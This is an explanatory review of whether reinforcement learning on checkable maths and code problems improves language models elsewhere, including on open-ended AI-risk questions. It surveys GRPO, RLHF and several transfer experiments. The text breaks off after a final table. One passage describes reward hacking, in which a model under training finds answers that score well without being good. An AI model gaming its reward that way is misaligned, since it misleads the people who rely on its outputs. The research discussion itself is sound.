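# Does reinforcement learning on mathematics and code improve AI reasoning about open-ended safety questions?

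## What is training with verifiable rewards, and which questions about AI risk cannot be checked this way?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on problems whose answers a program can check. A model writes several answers to a mathematics problem or programming task, a program scores each one, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Since late 2024, AI companies have used RLVR to build "reasoning models", which write long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. These models have improved quickly at competition mathematics and coding.

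Many questions about AI risk have no such check, including whether a plan to control a powerful system would work and what should count as deception by a machine. Researchers use the term *transfer* for improvement that training causes on kinds of tasks it did not include. If the skill that models gain from mathematics and code transfers to questions about AI risk, AI systems could soon help people think about them. Otherwise, the same training could produce models that are good at engineering but bad at deciding what is worth building.

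### How the training works

A language model begins as a base model, a network that has learned only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI, describes how much RLVR alone can improve such a model. The company trained a base model called DeepSeek-V3-Base on problems in mathematics, coding and logic, without first showing it worked solutions to imitate, and named the result DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

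Each training step began with 32 questions, and the model wrote 16 answers to each. A program then scored all 512 answers. For mathematics, the model had to put its final result in a fixed place, such as a box, where the program could compare it with the known answer. For code, a compiler ran the submission against a set of test cases. Answers also earned credit for keeping the reasoning inside a pair of marker tags, but the score did not depend on whether that reasoning was sound.

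The scores then feed an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each answer with the others that the model wrote to the same question. It computes an "advantage" for answer *i* out of a group of *G*:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here *r* is the score and "std" is the standard deviation of the scores in the group. Training raises the probability of an answer with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of one with a negative advantage.

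If one of four answers is right, the scores are 1, 0, 0, 0, and their mean is 0.25. The squared distances from the mean are 0.5625 for the right answer and 0.0625 for each wrong one. Their average is 0.1875, and the square root of that is about 0.433.

| Answer | Score | Score minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (right) | 1 | 0.75 | 1.73 |
| B (wrong) | 0 | -0.25 | -0.58 |
| C (wrong) | 0 | -0.25 | -0.58 |
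| D (wrong) | 0 | -0.25 | -0.58 |

*Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) writes out this version of the formula in full, with the number of answers as the divisor in the standard deviation. One variant, used in *VERPO* (2026), subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation, which would give 0.75 and -0.25 here.

The formula gives rare successes more weight. One right answer among 16 gets an advantage of about 3.87, while three right answers among four get only 0.58 each. If all the answers in a group receive the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question, however many of the answers were wrong, as *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out. So the method needs problems that the model solves only some of the time, and a scorer that can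 tell right answers from wrong ones.

Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the size of the differences between scores. Suppose a grader gives four essays 0.71, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.70. The advantages are 1.73 for the first essay and -0.58 for each of the others, the same as for one right answer and three wrong ones. This is harmless with a mathematics checker, because the difference between 1 and 0 is real. With an essay grader, a difference of 0.01 may be noise, but training reinforces it as strongly as the difference between a right and a wrong answer.

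Clipping removes the incentive to move an answer's probability very far in one update, and a penalty term discourages the model from drifting from a reference copy of itself. The checker doesn't evaluate the steps in an answer, and GRPO gives every token the same advantage, so training can reinforce a muddled argument that ends in a lucky guess and discourage a good one with a slip in its last line. Over many samples, training should still favor good steps because they lead to right answers more often.

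DeepSeek-R1-Zero's average accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the most common of several answers to each problem raised it to 86.7%. The model's responses also grew much longer, and it began to check its own work and try alternative approaches, although nobody had given it examples of doing so.

DeepSeek also reported that DeepSeek-R1-Zero wrote poorly readable text, mixed English and Chinese within one chain of reasoning, and performed only modestly at writing and open-domain question answering. The company attributed the modest performance to the narrow focus of the training. This is weak early evidence against easy transfer, because the model had also not received the ordinary training that teaches a model to write for a reader.

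### What else goes into a finished model

That ordinary training has two main parts, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) surveys. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a model learns to imitate example answers, usually written by people. SFT teaches a model to follow instructions and keep to a format, but good examples are expensive, and for qualities such as tone or harmlessness there may be no single correct answer to imitate.

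It is often easier to say which of two answers is better than to write the ideal one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes use of this. People compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score *r* that predicts their choices. In the usual formulation, the probability that people prefer answer *w* to answer *l* is

$$P(w \succ l) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_w - r_l)}}$$

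A one-point lead corresponds to a 73% chance of winning the comparison. Training then adjusts the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

The score is an estimate of what people like, so a language model under training can find answers that score well without being good, for instance by being long and emphatic. This is called reward hacking, and it is why DeepSeek's researchers refused to use learned reward models for reasoning problems. A program that checks a sum is much harder to exploit and takes almost no computing power to run. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, therefore advises engineers to make a task verifiable if they can. However, Liu and colleagues note that a checker usually captures a narrow notion of quality, and they regard RLVR as a complement to preference training.

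Companies combine the two. To build the finished DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek started again from DeepSeek-V3-Base and trained it first on thousands of example conversations, then with reinforcement learning, then with another round of SFT on both reasoning and other material. The last stage was reinforcement learning that combined rule-based scores with scores from reward models for helpfulness and safety. DeepSeek used the preference scores only in the last 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps because it had found that longer use could lead to reward hacking.

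Later models rely more on this mixture. StepFun reports in *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) that it drew 256 reasoning prompts with 16 responses each and 512 human-preference prompts with 8 responses each, or 4,096 responses of each kind. Another language model compares each response to a preference prompt with a fixed reference answer. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek replaced its older reward models with a model that grades hard-to-verify work against written rubrics.

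The term "verifiable rewards" is now used loosely. StepFun classes science and engineering questions as verifiable but scores them with a model-based verifier. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a single RLVR stage that covers safety and chat as well as mathematics and code. When one of these models gets better at discussing ethics, its training on mathematics is only one of several possible causes.

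Many finished models also have a thinking mode, in which they write a long private chain of reasoning before answering. RLVR shapes this kind of reasoning. When the mode is off, the same network answers almost immediately.

### Questions without a checker

A checker needs an answer key, or some test that can stand in for one. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, define a class of questions that have neither. A question is *conceptual*, in their sense, if it has two properties:

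- There is no ground truth that anyone can realistically get at, and no widely accepted method for resolving the question.
- People can still make progress on it by considering and debating arguments.

Whether utilitarianism is the best moral theory and whether GPT-5, an OpenAI model, is conscious are conceptual questions. Whether the Riemann hypothesis is true is a hard question but not a conceptual one, because mathematicians agree on what would count as a proof and could check one. Whether a certain chemical causes cancer is not conceptual either, since there are accepted ways of finding out. Many real problems have both conceptual and checkable parts. For example, one can prove that a set of requirements for a voting system is inconsistent, but not which requirements the system ought to meet.

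Many questions about AI risk combine parts that a program can check with parts that it can't. Suppose a researcher defines deception in an AI system as any statement that contradicts what the system internally represents as true. A program might, in principle, test whether a given statement meets this definition, but not whether the definition captures what people fear when they worry about deceptive AI. The definition would miss a system that misled its users with carefully selected truths, and whether that is a fatal flaw depends on what the concept is for. Once somebody has found a counterexample like this, others can examine it and agree that it is one. It is much harder to verify that no counterexamples remain, so a model that always claimed this would be hard to mark wrong. The skill used to judge definitions matters well beyond them if Joe Carlsmith is right in *Building AIs that do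 human-like philosophy* that philosophy is central to how people extend their concepts to new situations, something AI systems will have to do a great deal.

A more traditionally philosophical question is how an AI system should deal with copies of itself. Suppose two copies of one model bargain on behalf of rival companies. Each does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do badly if both cheat, and each knows that the other will reason exactly as it does. A program can add up the payoffs and check whether an answer follows from a particular theory of rational choice, but the theories disagree about whether a copy should cheat. On one view it should cooperate, because its choice is excellent evidence of what the other copy will choose, while on another it should cheat, because its choice does not cause the other's. Comparing payoffs does not settle the disagreement. Cooperating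 pairs earn more than cheating pairs, but defenders of cheating reply that each cooperator would have earned still more by cheating the partner it actually had. Whoever writes the checker therefore has to pick a theory first, and that choice determines which answer the checker marks correct.

Strategic questions cannot be checked this way for a different reason. Suppose a safety team has money for ten researchers and must choose between building tools for reading a model's internal workings and containing models that may be hostile. One choice would probably reduce the risk more than the other, but nobody can observe which in time to score an answer. The results take years to arrive, history can't be rerun with the other choice, and if no catastrophe happens, it is unclear whether the money prevented one. Programs can score parts of the problem, such as a dated forecast once the date has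 passed. But DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained for 10,400 steps with 512 scored answers each, more than five million in all, and decisions about research funding will never supply that much feedback.

People hope AI will help with such questions because experts produce little work on them compared with what AI might. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) argue in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* that once models can do risk-reducing work as well as human experts, they might produce far more of it than people do unaided, so much depends on whether this happens before dangerous capabilities arrive. Researchers can check some of this work with experiments and formal proofs, and Carlsmith proposes in *Can we safely automate alignment research* to automate the checkable part first and use it to help with the remaining conceptual work.

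The lack of an answer key also makes transfer hard to measure. Cooper and colleagues address this with LMCA, a dataset of arguments rated by experts. They assume that people can agree an objection is good even when they disagree about the conclusion.

### Three ways to look for transfer

The cleanest evidence comes from controlled experiments, in which researchers train copies of one model on different subjects or with different rewards and test them all on material outside the training. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), for example, compares training on mathematics, web and chat prompts and tests the resulting models in both checkable and open-ended domains. Two of its runs used the same prompts and differed only in whether a rule-based checker or a reward model scored the mathematics half, so a gap between them has to come from the reward. The main weakness of such experiments is that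 applying their results to a frontier model reasoning about AI risk takes a long extrapolation. Cost mostly limits them to small models and short training runs, and their open-ended tests tend to be everyday chat requests.

Comparing a model with its thinking mode on and off avoids that problem, since anyone with access to a leading model can do it on any questions they like. Cooper and colleagues made this comparison in 2025 and found that thinking did not typically improve models' ratings of philosophical arguments. But the switch only changes how much the model writes before answering, and the same RLVR-trained network is used in both settings. If thinking makes no difference, RLVR may still have improved the model's judgment, including in its short answers. If thinking helps, some of the gain may come from writing more before answering, which already helped models that had only been told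 to think step by step.

The remaining approach is to follow successive releases over time. Cooper and colleagues do this in their 2026 work by plotting scores for each company's most capable model at its release date. This approach measures the systems people would use and can pick up slow trends. It reveals little about causes, because nearly everything changes between releases, including the size of the base model, the text it learned from, the example answers, the preference data and the rubrics. Outsiders rarely know the details. In their 2025 paper, the same researchers warned that some of these changes could make reasoning worse, since training a model to please its users can damage its judgment, and safety training might make it less willing to question widely accepted ideas. Scores could therefore rise without any transfer from mathematics, or stay flat because other parts of the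 training cancelled out real transfer.

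## Does training on mathematics alone improve a model in other subjects with right answers?

Training a language model on mathematics alone often makes it better at programming and science questions too. Four groups of researchers have run controlled experiments on this, and their results for planning, law, medicine and following instructions range from large gains to clear losses.

Transfer should be easier in these experiments than on open-ended questions, because every test still has right answers. If skill from mathematics did not carry over even to programming, there would be little reason to expect it to carry over to arguments about AI risk. Successful transfer to programming is weaker evidence that the skill would reach those arguments, because a model could get better at finding answers that can be checked against a key without getting better at judging open-ended arguments. The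 models are also small compared with frontier models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network).

### One base model trained in two ways

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, Alibaba's 14-billion-parameter base model, on about 47,000 mathematics problems and nothing else. They trained one copy by reinforcement learning (RL), using GRPO and rewarding correct final answers. They trained two others by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to imitate solutions written by a larger model, Qwen3-32B, with its thinking mode on for one copy and off for the other. They kept only solutions that reached the right answer.

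They then gave each copy four tests in mathematics, four in other kinds of reasoning, and four they classed as "non-reasoning" because the answers need little working out. The SFT column below shows results for the copy that imitated thinking-mode solutions.

| Test | Base model | After RL | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 9.3 | 38.0 | 37.0 |
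| MATH500 (mathematics) | 60.4 | 87.8 | 85.0 |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad mathematics) | 27.9 | 33.8 | 25.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| HeadQA (healthcare exams) | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 74.0 | 38.2 |
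| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |
| HaluEval (spotting invented facts) | 35.7 | 40.7 | 2.3 |

The RL copy improved on all twelve tests. The SFT copy did almost as well on three of the four mathematics tests and also improved in science and planning. However, it got worse at programming, and its scores on the non-reasoning tests fell sharply.

To summarize such results in one number, Huan and colleagues define a Transferability Index. For a group of tests *g*, they first average the relative gains over the base model:

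$$\Delta R_g = \frac{1}{|B_g|} \sum_{b \in B_g} \frac{R_b^{\text{model}} - R_b^{\text{base}}}{R_b^{\text{base}}}$$

Here *B* is the set of tests in the group and *R* is the score on one test. The index is this average as a percentage of the same average for mathematics:

$$\text{TI}_g = \frac{\Delta R_g}{\Delta R_{\text{math}}} \times 100$$

An index of 50 means the relative gain outside mathematics was half the gain within it, and a negative index means scores fell.

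For the RL copy, the relative gains on the four mathematics tests are 3.28, 3.09, 0.45 and 0.21, which average 1.76. On the non-reasoning tests they are 1.82 for CoQA, 0.09 for MC-TACO, 0.01 for IFEval and 0.14 for HaluEval, which average 0.52. The index is the second average as a percentage of the first, or about 29.

Most of that 29 comes from CoQA, without which the index would be below 5. The base model got only 10% on CoQA, so an 18-point gain counts as a relative gain of 182%, while a 6-point gain on MC-TACO counts as 9%. A base model can contain the information needed to answer a question but not state the answer in the form a grader expects, so some of the gain on CoQA may come from learning to answer questions at all.

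The index for other kinds of reasoning has the same weakness. The paper gives it as 79.6, although applying the formula to the printed scores gives about 84. Most of it comes from ACPBench, a planning test on which the base model scored 10.7. Without that test, the index would be 15. The same base model scored 54.3 on ACPBench in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), so the score probably depends heavily on how researchers run the test. The gains of 15 points in science and 11 in programming are therefore better evidence of transfer than the index.

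The index can also mislead when a model has gained little in mathematics, because it divides by that gain. The SFT copy that imitated solutions without thinking has a non-reasoning index of -250, compared with -41 for the copy in the table. Yet it lost less on the non-reasoning tests, averaging 29.0 compared with 21.1 for the other copy.

### Why imitation did more damage

Huan and colleagues had first noticed the difference between RL and SFT in an audit of more than 20 openly available reasoning models. All nine SFT models for which they list an index did worse than their starting models on non-reasoning tests, while five of the six RL models did better. Eight of the nine SFT models improved on other kinds of reasoning, so SFT still allowed skill to spread to related subjects and mostly harmed non-reasoning abilities.

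The audit alone doesn't show that the training method caused this, because the SFT and RL models mostly had different starting points. Seven of the nine SFT models started from models that companies had already tuned to follow instructions, so they had more ability to lose, while all six RL models started from base models with more room to improve. In the experiment on Qwen3-14B-Base, both methods started from the same model, and RL still did better.

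Part of the damage may come from how the model formatted its answers. HaluEval tests whether a model can tell factual statements from invented ones, and a model that guessed would score far above the SFT copy's 2.3%. The SFT copy probably often failed to give an answer the grader could parse, which is a real defect but not the same as losing the ability to spot falsehoods.

The researchers also recorded the models' internal activity on test questions, reduced it to two dimensions, and measured how far its average position had moved from that of the base model. On mathematics questions, the RL copy had moved 8.5 units and the thinking SFT copy 19.2. On non-reasoning questions, the distances were nearly equal, at 36.9 and 38.2, although the RL copy had improved on these tests and the SFT copy had collapsed. The size of the movement therefore can't fully explain the difference in performance.

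The models differ more clearly in their choice of words. Huan and colleagues asked each model to write a resignation email with its title in double angle brackets, then checked which tokens the base model would have ranked differently. They found 14 such tokens in the RL copy's answer and 158 in the SFT copy's, many of them words such as "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively". SFT had taught the model to deliberate like its teacher, and it did so even when writing a short email.

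SFT makes a model copy its teacher's habits, including those unrelated to getting the answer right, whereas RL reinforces answers that the model wrote itself. Researchers call training on a model's own answers *on-policy*. The version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* accepted for a 2026 conference names on-policy training as the key to transfer, whether the model is trained with RL or supervised learning. If that is right, where the training text comes from matters more than whether the training uses rewards.

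Other work makes the contrast between RL and SFT less sharp. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reports that SFT on long chains of reasoning can first lower performance in other subjects and then raise it with further training. Huan and colleagues trained for only one and a half passes through their solutions, so they may have stopped before performance recovered. *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* compares the two methods on questions about cause and effect. RL generalized better only for certain combinations of model size and training questions, and it worked when the model was already fairly competent at the task.

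### Law, finance and medicine

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) reached a more pessimistic conclusion about RL in *Breaking Barriers*. They sorted tests into mathematics, code and "knowledge-intensive" reasoning, which includes law, finance, medicine and checking facts against tables. They expected these last subjects to require more background knowledge and interpretive judgment, with fewer fixed steps to follow. That makes this group the closest in these experiments to questions about AI risk, although its questions still have an answer key.

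In their first study, which was observational, they compared 18 openly available models with the models they had started from, using 16 tests. The makers of all 18 had disclosed the RL training data. On average, accuracy rose by 2.87 percentage points in the subjects a model had trained on and fell by 3.19 points in the others. Models trained on mathematics, code or both improved by 11.08 points on mathematics and 5.82 on code but fell by 0.27 on the knowledge-intensive tests.

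Results for individual models varied widely around these averages. One coding model with 7 billion parameters gained 30 points in its own subject and lost 23 elsewhere, while the 14-billion-parameter model from the same family gained about 25 points in both. Twelve of the 18 models got worse outside their training subjects, but eight also got worse within them. A model that didn't improve in its own subject had no gain to transfer, so the average partly reflects unsuccessful training.

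In the second study, a controlled experiment, Hu and colleagues trained three copies of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They trained each copy on 40,000 problems from one of three groups, which were mathematics, code and knowledge-intensive subjects. The copy trained on mathematics gained 3.13 points in mathematics and lost 1.81 points across the other two groups. It improved on code, so the loss came from the knowledge-intensive tests. The copy trained on code also got significantly worse on those tests.

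Hu and colleagues repeated the mathematics run with another RL algorithm and got similar results. When they started from a different model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the gains were 6.47 points in mathematics and 1.41 points in other subjects, both statistically significant. They count this run as further evidence of poor generalization because the gap between the two gains was again about 5 points. That describes the gap fairly, but training on mathematics still improved this model's average score in other subjects.

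The copy trained on knowledge-intensive problems improved in mathematics but got worse on the knowledge-intensive tests themselves. Hu and colleagues suggest that these subjects are too varied for training on some of them to help with others. Another possibility is that a 1.5-billion-parameter model lacks the facts that such questions need, and rewarding its answers cannot supply them. Since training on knowledge-intensive problems didn't raise these scores, it is less surprising that training on mathematics didn't either.

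Some of the tests may also be poor measures of these models' reasoning. A finance model with 8 billion parameters fell from 3.26% to 1.28% on PubMedQA, a medical test whose answers are "yes", "no" or "maybe". Guessing would have scored much higher, so both versions of the model were probably failing to answer in the required form.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Huan and colleagues report that RL on mathematics generalizes well, but Hu and colleagues disagree. Much of the disagreement comes from their use of different tests. Both teams found gains in programming. Huan's team also found large gains in science and planning, which Hu's team did not test. The only knowledge-intensive subject both teams tested was medicine, where Huan's team found a gain of only 2.6 points on HeadQA. Neither team's results suggest that mathematics training makes a model much better at medicine.

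The starting models differ too. Qwen3-14B-Base had never been tuned to answer questions, so RL could teach it to finish an answer, put it in the right place and reason at length before giving it, which would all help in many subjects. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B had already learned from the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, so it had probably made most of those gains before the experiment. More training on mathematics was likely to teach it skills more specific to mathematics. Qwen3-14B-Base is also larger and had more knowledge to apply to other subjects once it reasoned better.

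Finally, the two teams averaged their results differently. Huan and colleagues gave each test equal weight and measured gains relative to the starting score, which magnifies improvement from a low base. Hu and colleagues measured gains in percentage points and weighted each test by its number of questions and repetitions, so one large test can outweigh several small ones. A model that improved greatly on a small planning test but did slightly worse on a large legal one could show an average gain by the first method and an average loss by the second.

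### Subjects that need their own training data

In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) built a collection called Guru to study which subjects benefit from training on mathematics. It contains 92,000 checkable problems covering mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation (predicting a program's output or input) and questions about tables.

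For their transfer experiment, they drew 3,000 problems from each subject and trained a separate copy of two base models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B, on each subject. The models improved at mathematics, code and science even when trained on a different subject. The models improved little at logic, simulation or tables unless trained on that subject. The pattern was similar for both model sizes.

Cheng, Hao and colleagues suspect that the cause is the text that base models learn from, which includes a great deal of mathematics, code and science. On this view, RL on almost any reasoning problem can bring out what a model has already learned about these subjects, but logic grids and unusual tables require it to learn something new. Researchers disagree about whether RL adds ability or only draws it out. The team did not test its idea by varying the text the base model was trained on, and the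 difficulty of the tests could also explain the results. Within mathematics and code, training on other subjects readily raised scores on the easier tests but raised them much less on the harder ones. The tests with the lowest starting scores, such as the ARC-AGI puzzles about patterns in colored grids, showed almost no gain.

A model can be strong at competition mathematics and still fail almost completely at a kind of deduction that seems closely related. Open-Reasoner-Zero, a 32-billion-parameter model that another team trained mainly on mathematics, scored 47.5% on AIME 2024, while a model of the same size trained on all of Guru scored 34.9%. But on Zebra Puzzle, where a solver works out from a list of clues who owns what, Open-Reasoner-Zero scored 0.5% and the Guru model 45.2%. Guru included puzzles of this type, so these scores don't show how well the Guru model would handle logic in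 general.

Training on harder mathematics problems improved the 7-billion-parameter model at mathematics but not at programming. When the team trained it on a harder selection of problems, it scored 21.7% on AIME 2024, against 15.8% with the unfiltered problems. But its score on HumanEval, a test of fairly simple programming, was 73.1% instead of 82.3%, and accuracy on that test collapsed after about 100 training steps. Results on harder programming barely changed. This is a single comparison on one small model, but if the result holds more widely, the difficult problems that companies need to keep improving their models at mathematics may be poor material for improving them at anything else.

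By contrast, training on all six subjects together worked about as well for each subject as training on that subject alone, and sometimes better. The combined run also had more data, with 18,000 problems rather than 3,000. But the subjects did not seem to interfere with each other. A company that wants a model to reason well about tables can therefore add problems about tables to the training data, though it can't add questions with no answer key in this way.

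### The same training with opposite effects

In 2026, Cheng, Huang and colleagues tried to explain why such experiments conflict. They trained two models with the same RL method for 200 steps on the about 48,000 mathematics problems that Huan and colleagues had collected. The models were Qwen3-14B-Base again and Gemma-3-12B-IT, a 12-billion-parameter model that Google had already tuned to follow instructions. They also trained both by SFT on 40,000 solutions from Qwen3-32B.

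The table gives some of the scores before and after RL.

| Test | Qwen3-14B-Base | Gemma-3-12B-IT |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 14.3 → 33.1 | 25.9 → 28.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.4 → 35.3 | 30.5 → 30.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| HEAD-QA (healthcare exams) | 36.1 → 37.0 | 39.2 → 38.7 |
| ToolUse (using software tools) | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |
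| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 50.0 → 63.5 | 76.5 → 68.1 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |

After RL, Qwen improved on eight of the 14 tests outside mathematics and Gemma on four. The two models moved in opposite directions on eight of the tests. Gemma had learned much less mathematics from the training, so it had less to transfer. SFT again did more harm than RL, making Gemma worse on all 14 tests and Qwen worse on ten. But after SFT Qwen also scored 63.0% on AIME 2024 and 56.1% on GPQA-Diamond, well above its scores after RL.

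The Qwen run nearly repeats the earlier experiment by Huan and colleagues, but the results agree only partly. Programming, science and planning improved in both. On IFEval, however, Huan and colleagues reported a gain of 0.8 points, while the later run showed a loss of 6.6. On HaluEval, they reported a gain of 5.0 points, while the later run showed a loss of 6.7. The claim that RL on mathematics leaves a model's everyday abilities intact therefore rests on results that can change from gains to losses when another team repeats nearly the same training.

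Cheng, Huang and colleagues also trained a copy of Qwen on the same mathematics plus 5,000 programming problems. This copy did better than the mathematics-only copy on programming and on AIME 2024, where it reached 46.2%, but its score for following instructions fell further, to 56.7%.

To find out what RL had changed, the researchers compared 16 answers from the base model with 16 from the mathematics-trained Qwen on each of 240 questions. Another language model described the strategy behind each answer and grouped answers that used the same strategy. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 for the base model to 2.66 for the trained model. On one programming question, the base model's answers used three strategies, while the trained model's answers all used a single strategy. But about 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that did not appear in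 any of the base model's 16 answers to the same question.

They explain transfer with a simplified mathematical model in which a language model first picks a strategy and then carries it out. Training makes strategies more likely if they led to right answers on the training problems, and this preference carries over to new problems that the network represents in a similar way. Let *S* be the set of strategies that training favors for a new problem and *M* the set of strategies that would work on it. If *P*₀ is the base model's probability of choosing a strategy, then after long training the probability of choosing one that works is

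$$P_{\text{RL}}(M) = \frac{P_0(S \cap M)}{P_0(S)}$$

In other words, the model drops every strategy outside *S* and keeps its old preferences among those that remain.

Suppose a base model chooses strategy A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%, and that training on mathematics eliminates C while keeping A and B in the same proportion. The model now chooses B 37.5% of the time (30/80) and never chooses C, so it improves on new problems that need B and gets worse on those that need C, although it has learned no new strategy. A different base model could improve where this one got worse, because it might initially choose the strategies at different rates or treat different problems as similar.

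The same reasoning may explain why SFT causes more forgetting. RL rewards any strategy that reaches the right answer, while SFT reinforces only those the teacher demonstrated. If the teacher always used A, B would disappear as well. Imitating Qwen3-32B harmed Gemma more than Qwen, and Cheng, Huang and colleagues think this is because the teacher's strategies were closer to Qwen's.

This theory fits all four sets of results, but so far it explains them mainly after the fact. Its mathematics relies on simplifying assumptions, including that all problems share a fixed list of strategies. The evidence from counting strategies comes from six tests in mathematics, science and programming, and the trained model had improved on all of them. This evidence shows that RL narrows a model's choice of methods where the model improves, but not whether losing strategies caused the declines in tool use and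 following instructions. To make predictions with the theory, we would have to identify in advance which strategies a new kind of problem needs and whether success in mathematics rewards them. This is hard even for programming questions, where we can at least see which strategies produce working code.

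## Does it improve open-ended answers that have no single right answer?

Training a base model on mathematics alone can greatly raise its scores on tests of everyday conversation. Much of that gain probably comes from learning to give a proper answer at all, because models that could already hold a conversation have gained little from the same training.

The most informative experiment is in *Where and What to Reward?*, by researchers at the University of California, Riverside. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, in eight ways that differed only in the training prompts and the source of the reward.

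### The prompts, the rewards and the tests

The team drew 5,000 prompts each from competition mathematics problems, web questions with known answers (mostly in science and engineering), and ordinary chat requests, such as one for affordable places to stay in Hong Kong.

Some runs checked final answers with a verifier, either a rule-based program for mathematics or a small language model for the web questions. Other runs used a reward model, which scored the whole response without a reference answer.

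Two tests measured the quality of open-ended answers, both using Alibaba's language model Qwen2-72B-Instruct as the judge. AlpacaEval 2 compares the model's answers to 805 prompts with GPT-4 Turbo's. The score is the percentage of comparisons the model wins, after a statistical correction for length. Arena-Hard compares the model's answers to 500 prompts with those of an older version of GPT-4. For this test, the judge compares each pair twice, with the order swapped, and clear wins and losses count three times as much as narrow ones.

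| Training | MATH500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 71.6 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| SFT on mathematics | 65.8 | 5.2 | 25.5 |
| SFT on chat | 46.2 | 2.6 | 12.6 |
| RL on mathematics, verifier | 79.8 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| RL on mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| RL on web questions, verifier | 77.6 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| RL on web questions, reward model | 78.6 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
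| RL on half web (verifier), half chat (reward model) | 77.6 | 43.6 | 72.9 |
| RL on half mathematics (verifier), half chat (reward model) | 81.0 | 46.5 | 76.3 |
| RL on half mathematics, half chat, reward model for both | 78.6 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| RL on chat, reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

RL on mathematics with a verifier raised the model's score by 25.6 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 37.7 points on Arena-Hard, which is 45% and 71% of the gains from RL on chat. SFT on worked mathematics solutions changed each score by only about a point.

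Training on more checkable data did not close the gap. Another team trained General-Reasoner-4B from the same base model on 230,000 web questions. It scored 30.3 and 65.0, about the same as the model trained on 5,000 mathematics problems.

The type of reward also affected the results. When half the prompts were mathematics and half were chat, scoring the mathematics answers with a verifier instead of the reward model lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score from 54.0 to 46.5, left Arena-Hard almost unchanged, and raised MATH500 slightly. The team repeated only one of its eight configurations, and those two runs differed by 1.5 points on AlpacaEval 2, so gaps of a few points elsewhere in the table may be noise.

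### Why the two kinds of gain behaved differently

The mathematics scores barely depended on how the team trained the model. The chat run nearly matched the mathematics run on MATH500, although only 4.4% of the chat prompts concerned mathematics or statistics. Training on just 1,000 chat prompts raised the MATH500 score to 76.4. The AlpacaEval 2 score kept rising with more prompts, from 34.8 with 1,000 to 61.2 with 5,000.

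The Riverside team suggests that a strong reward model already tracks correctness to some extent, so training on chat indirectly rewards good reasoning. But a verifier that checks only the final answer doesn't reward clarity or useful detail. The team also points out that the choice of reward matters most when answers to a prompt can differ in more than their final result. Replacing the verifier with the reward model added 12.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 for web questions, but only 4.4 for competition problems.

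This explains why the verifier runs stopped improving at a low level, but not why they improved by 25 points or more if the verifier doesn't reward the qualities the test measures. Either better reasoning helps with everyday requests, or the base model had faults that almost any successful RL would remove.

### Conflicting results from other mathematics-trained models

Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, concluded that reasoning learned from RLVR does not generalize well to open-ended tasks. One of the models they tested was SimpleRL-Zoo, which another team trained from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics alone. Their tests included WildBench, which scores answers to real users' requests from -100 to 100, and a creative writing test in which the model writes story chapters.

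| Model | AlpacaEval 2 | WildBench | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (base model) | 4.5 | -65.8 | 39.1 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo (RL on mathematics) | 35.4 | 4.9 | 53.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (Alibaba's chat version) | 37.1 | 22.2 | 49.8 |
| Base model after RL on chat with a reward model | 54.0 | 22.2 | 54.0 |

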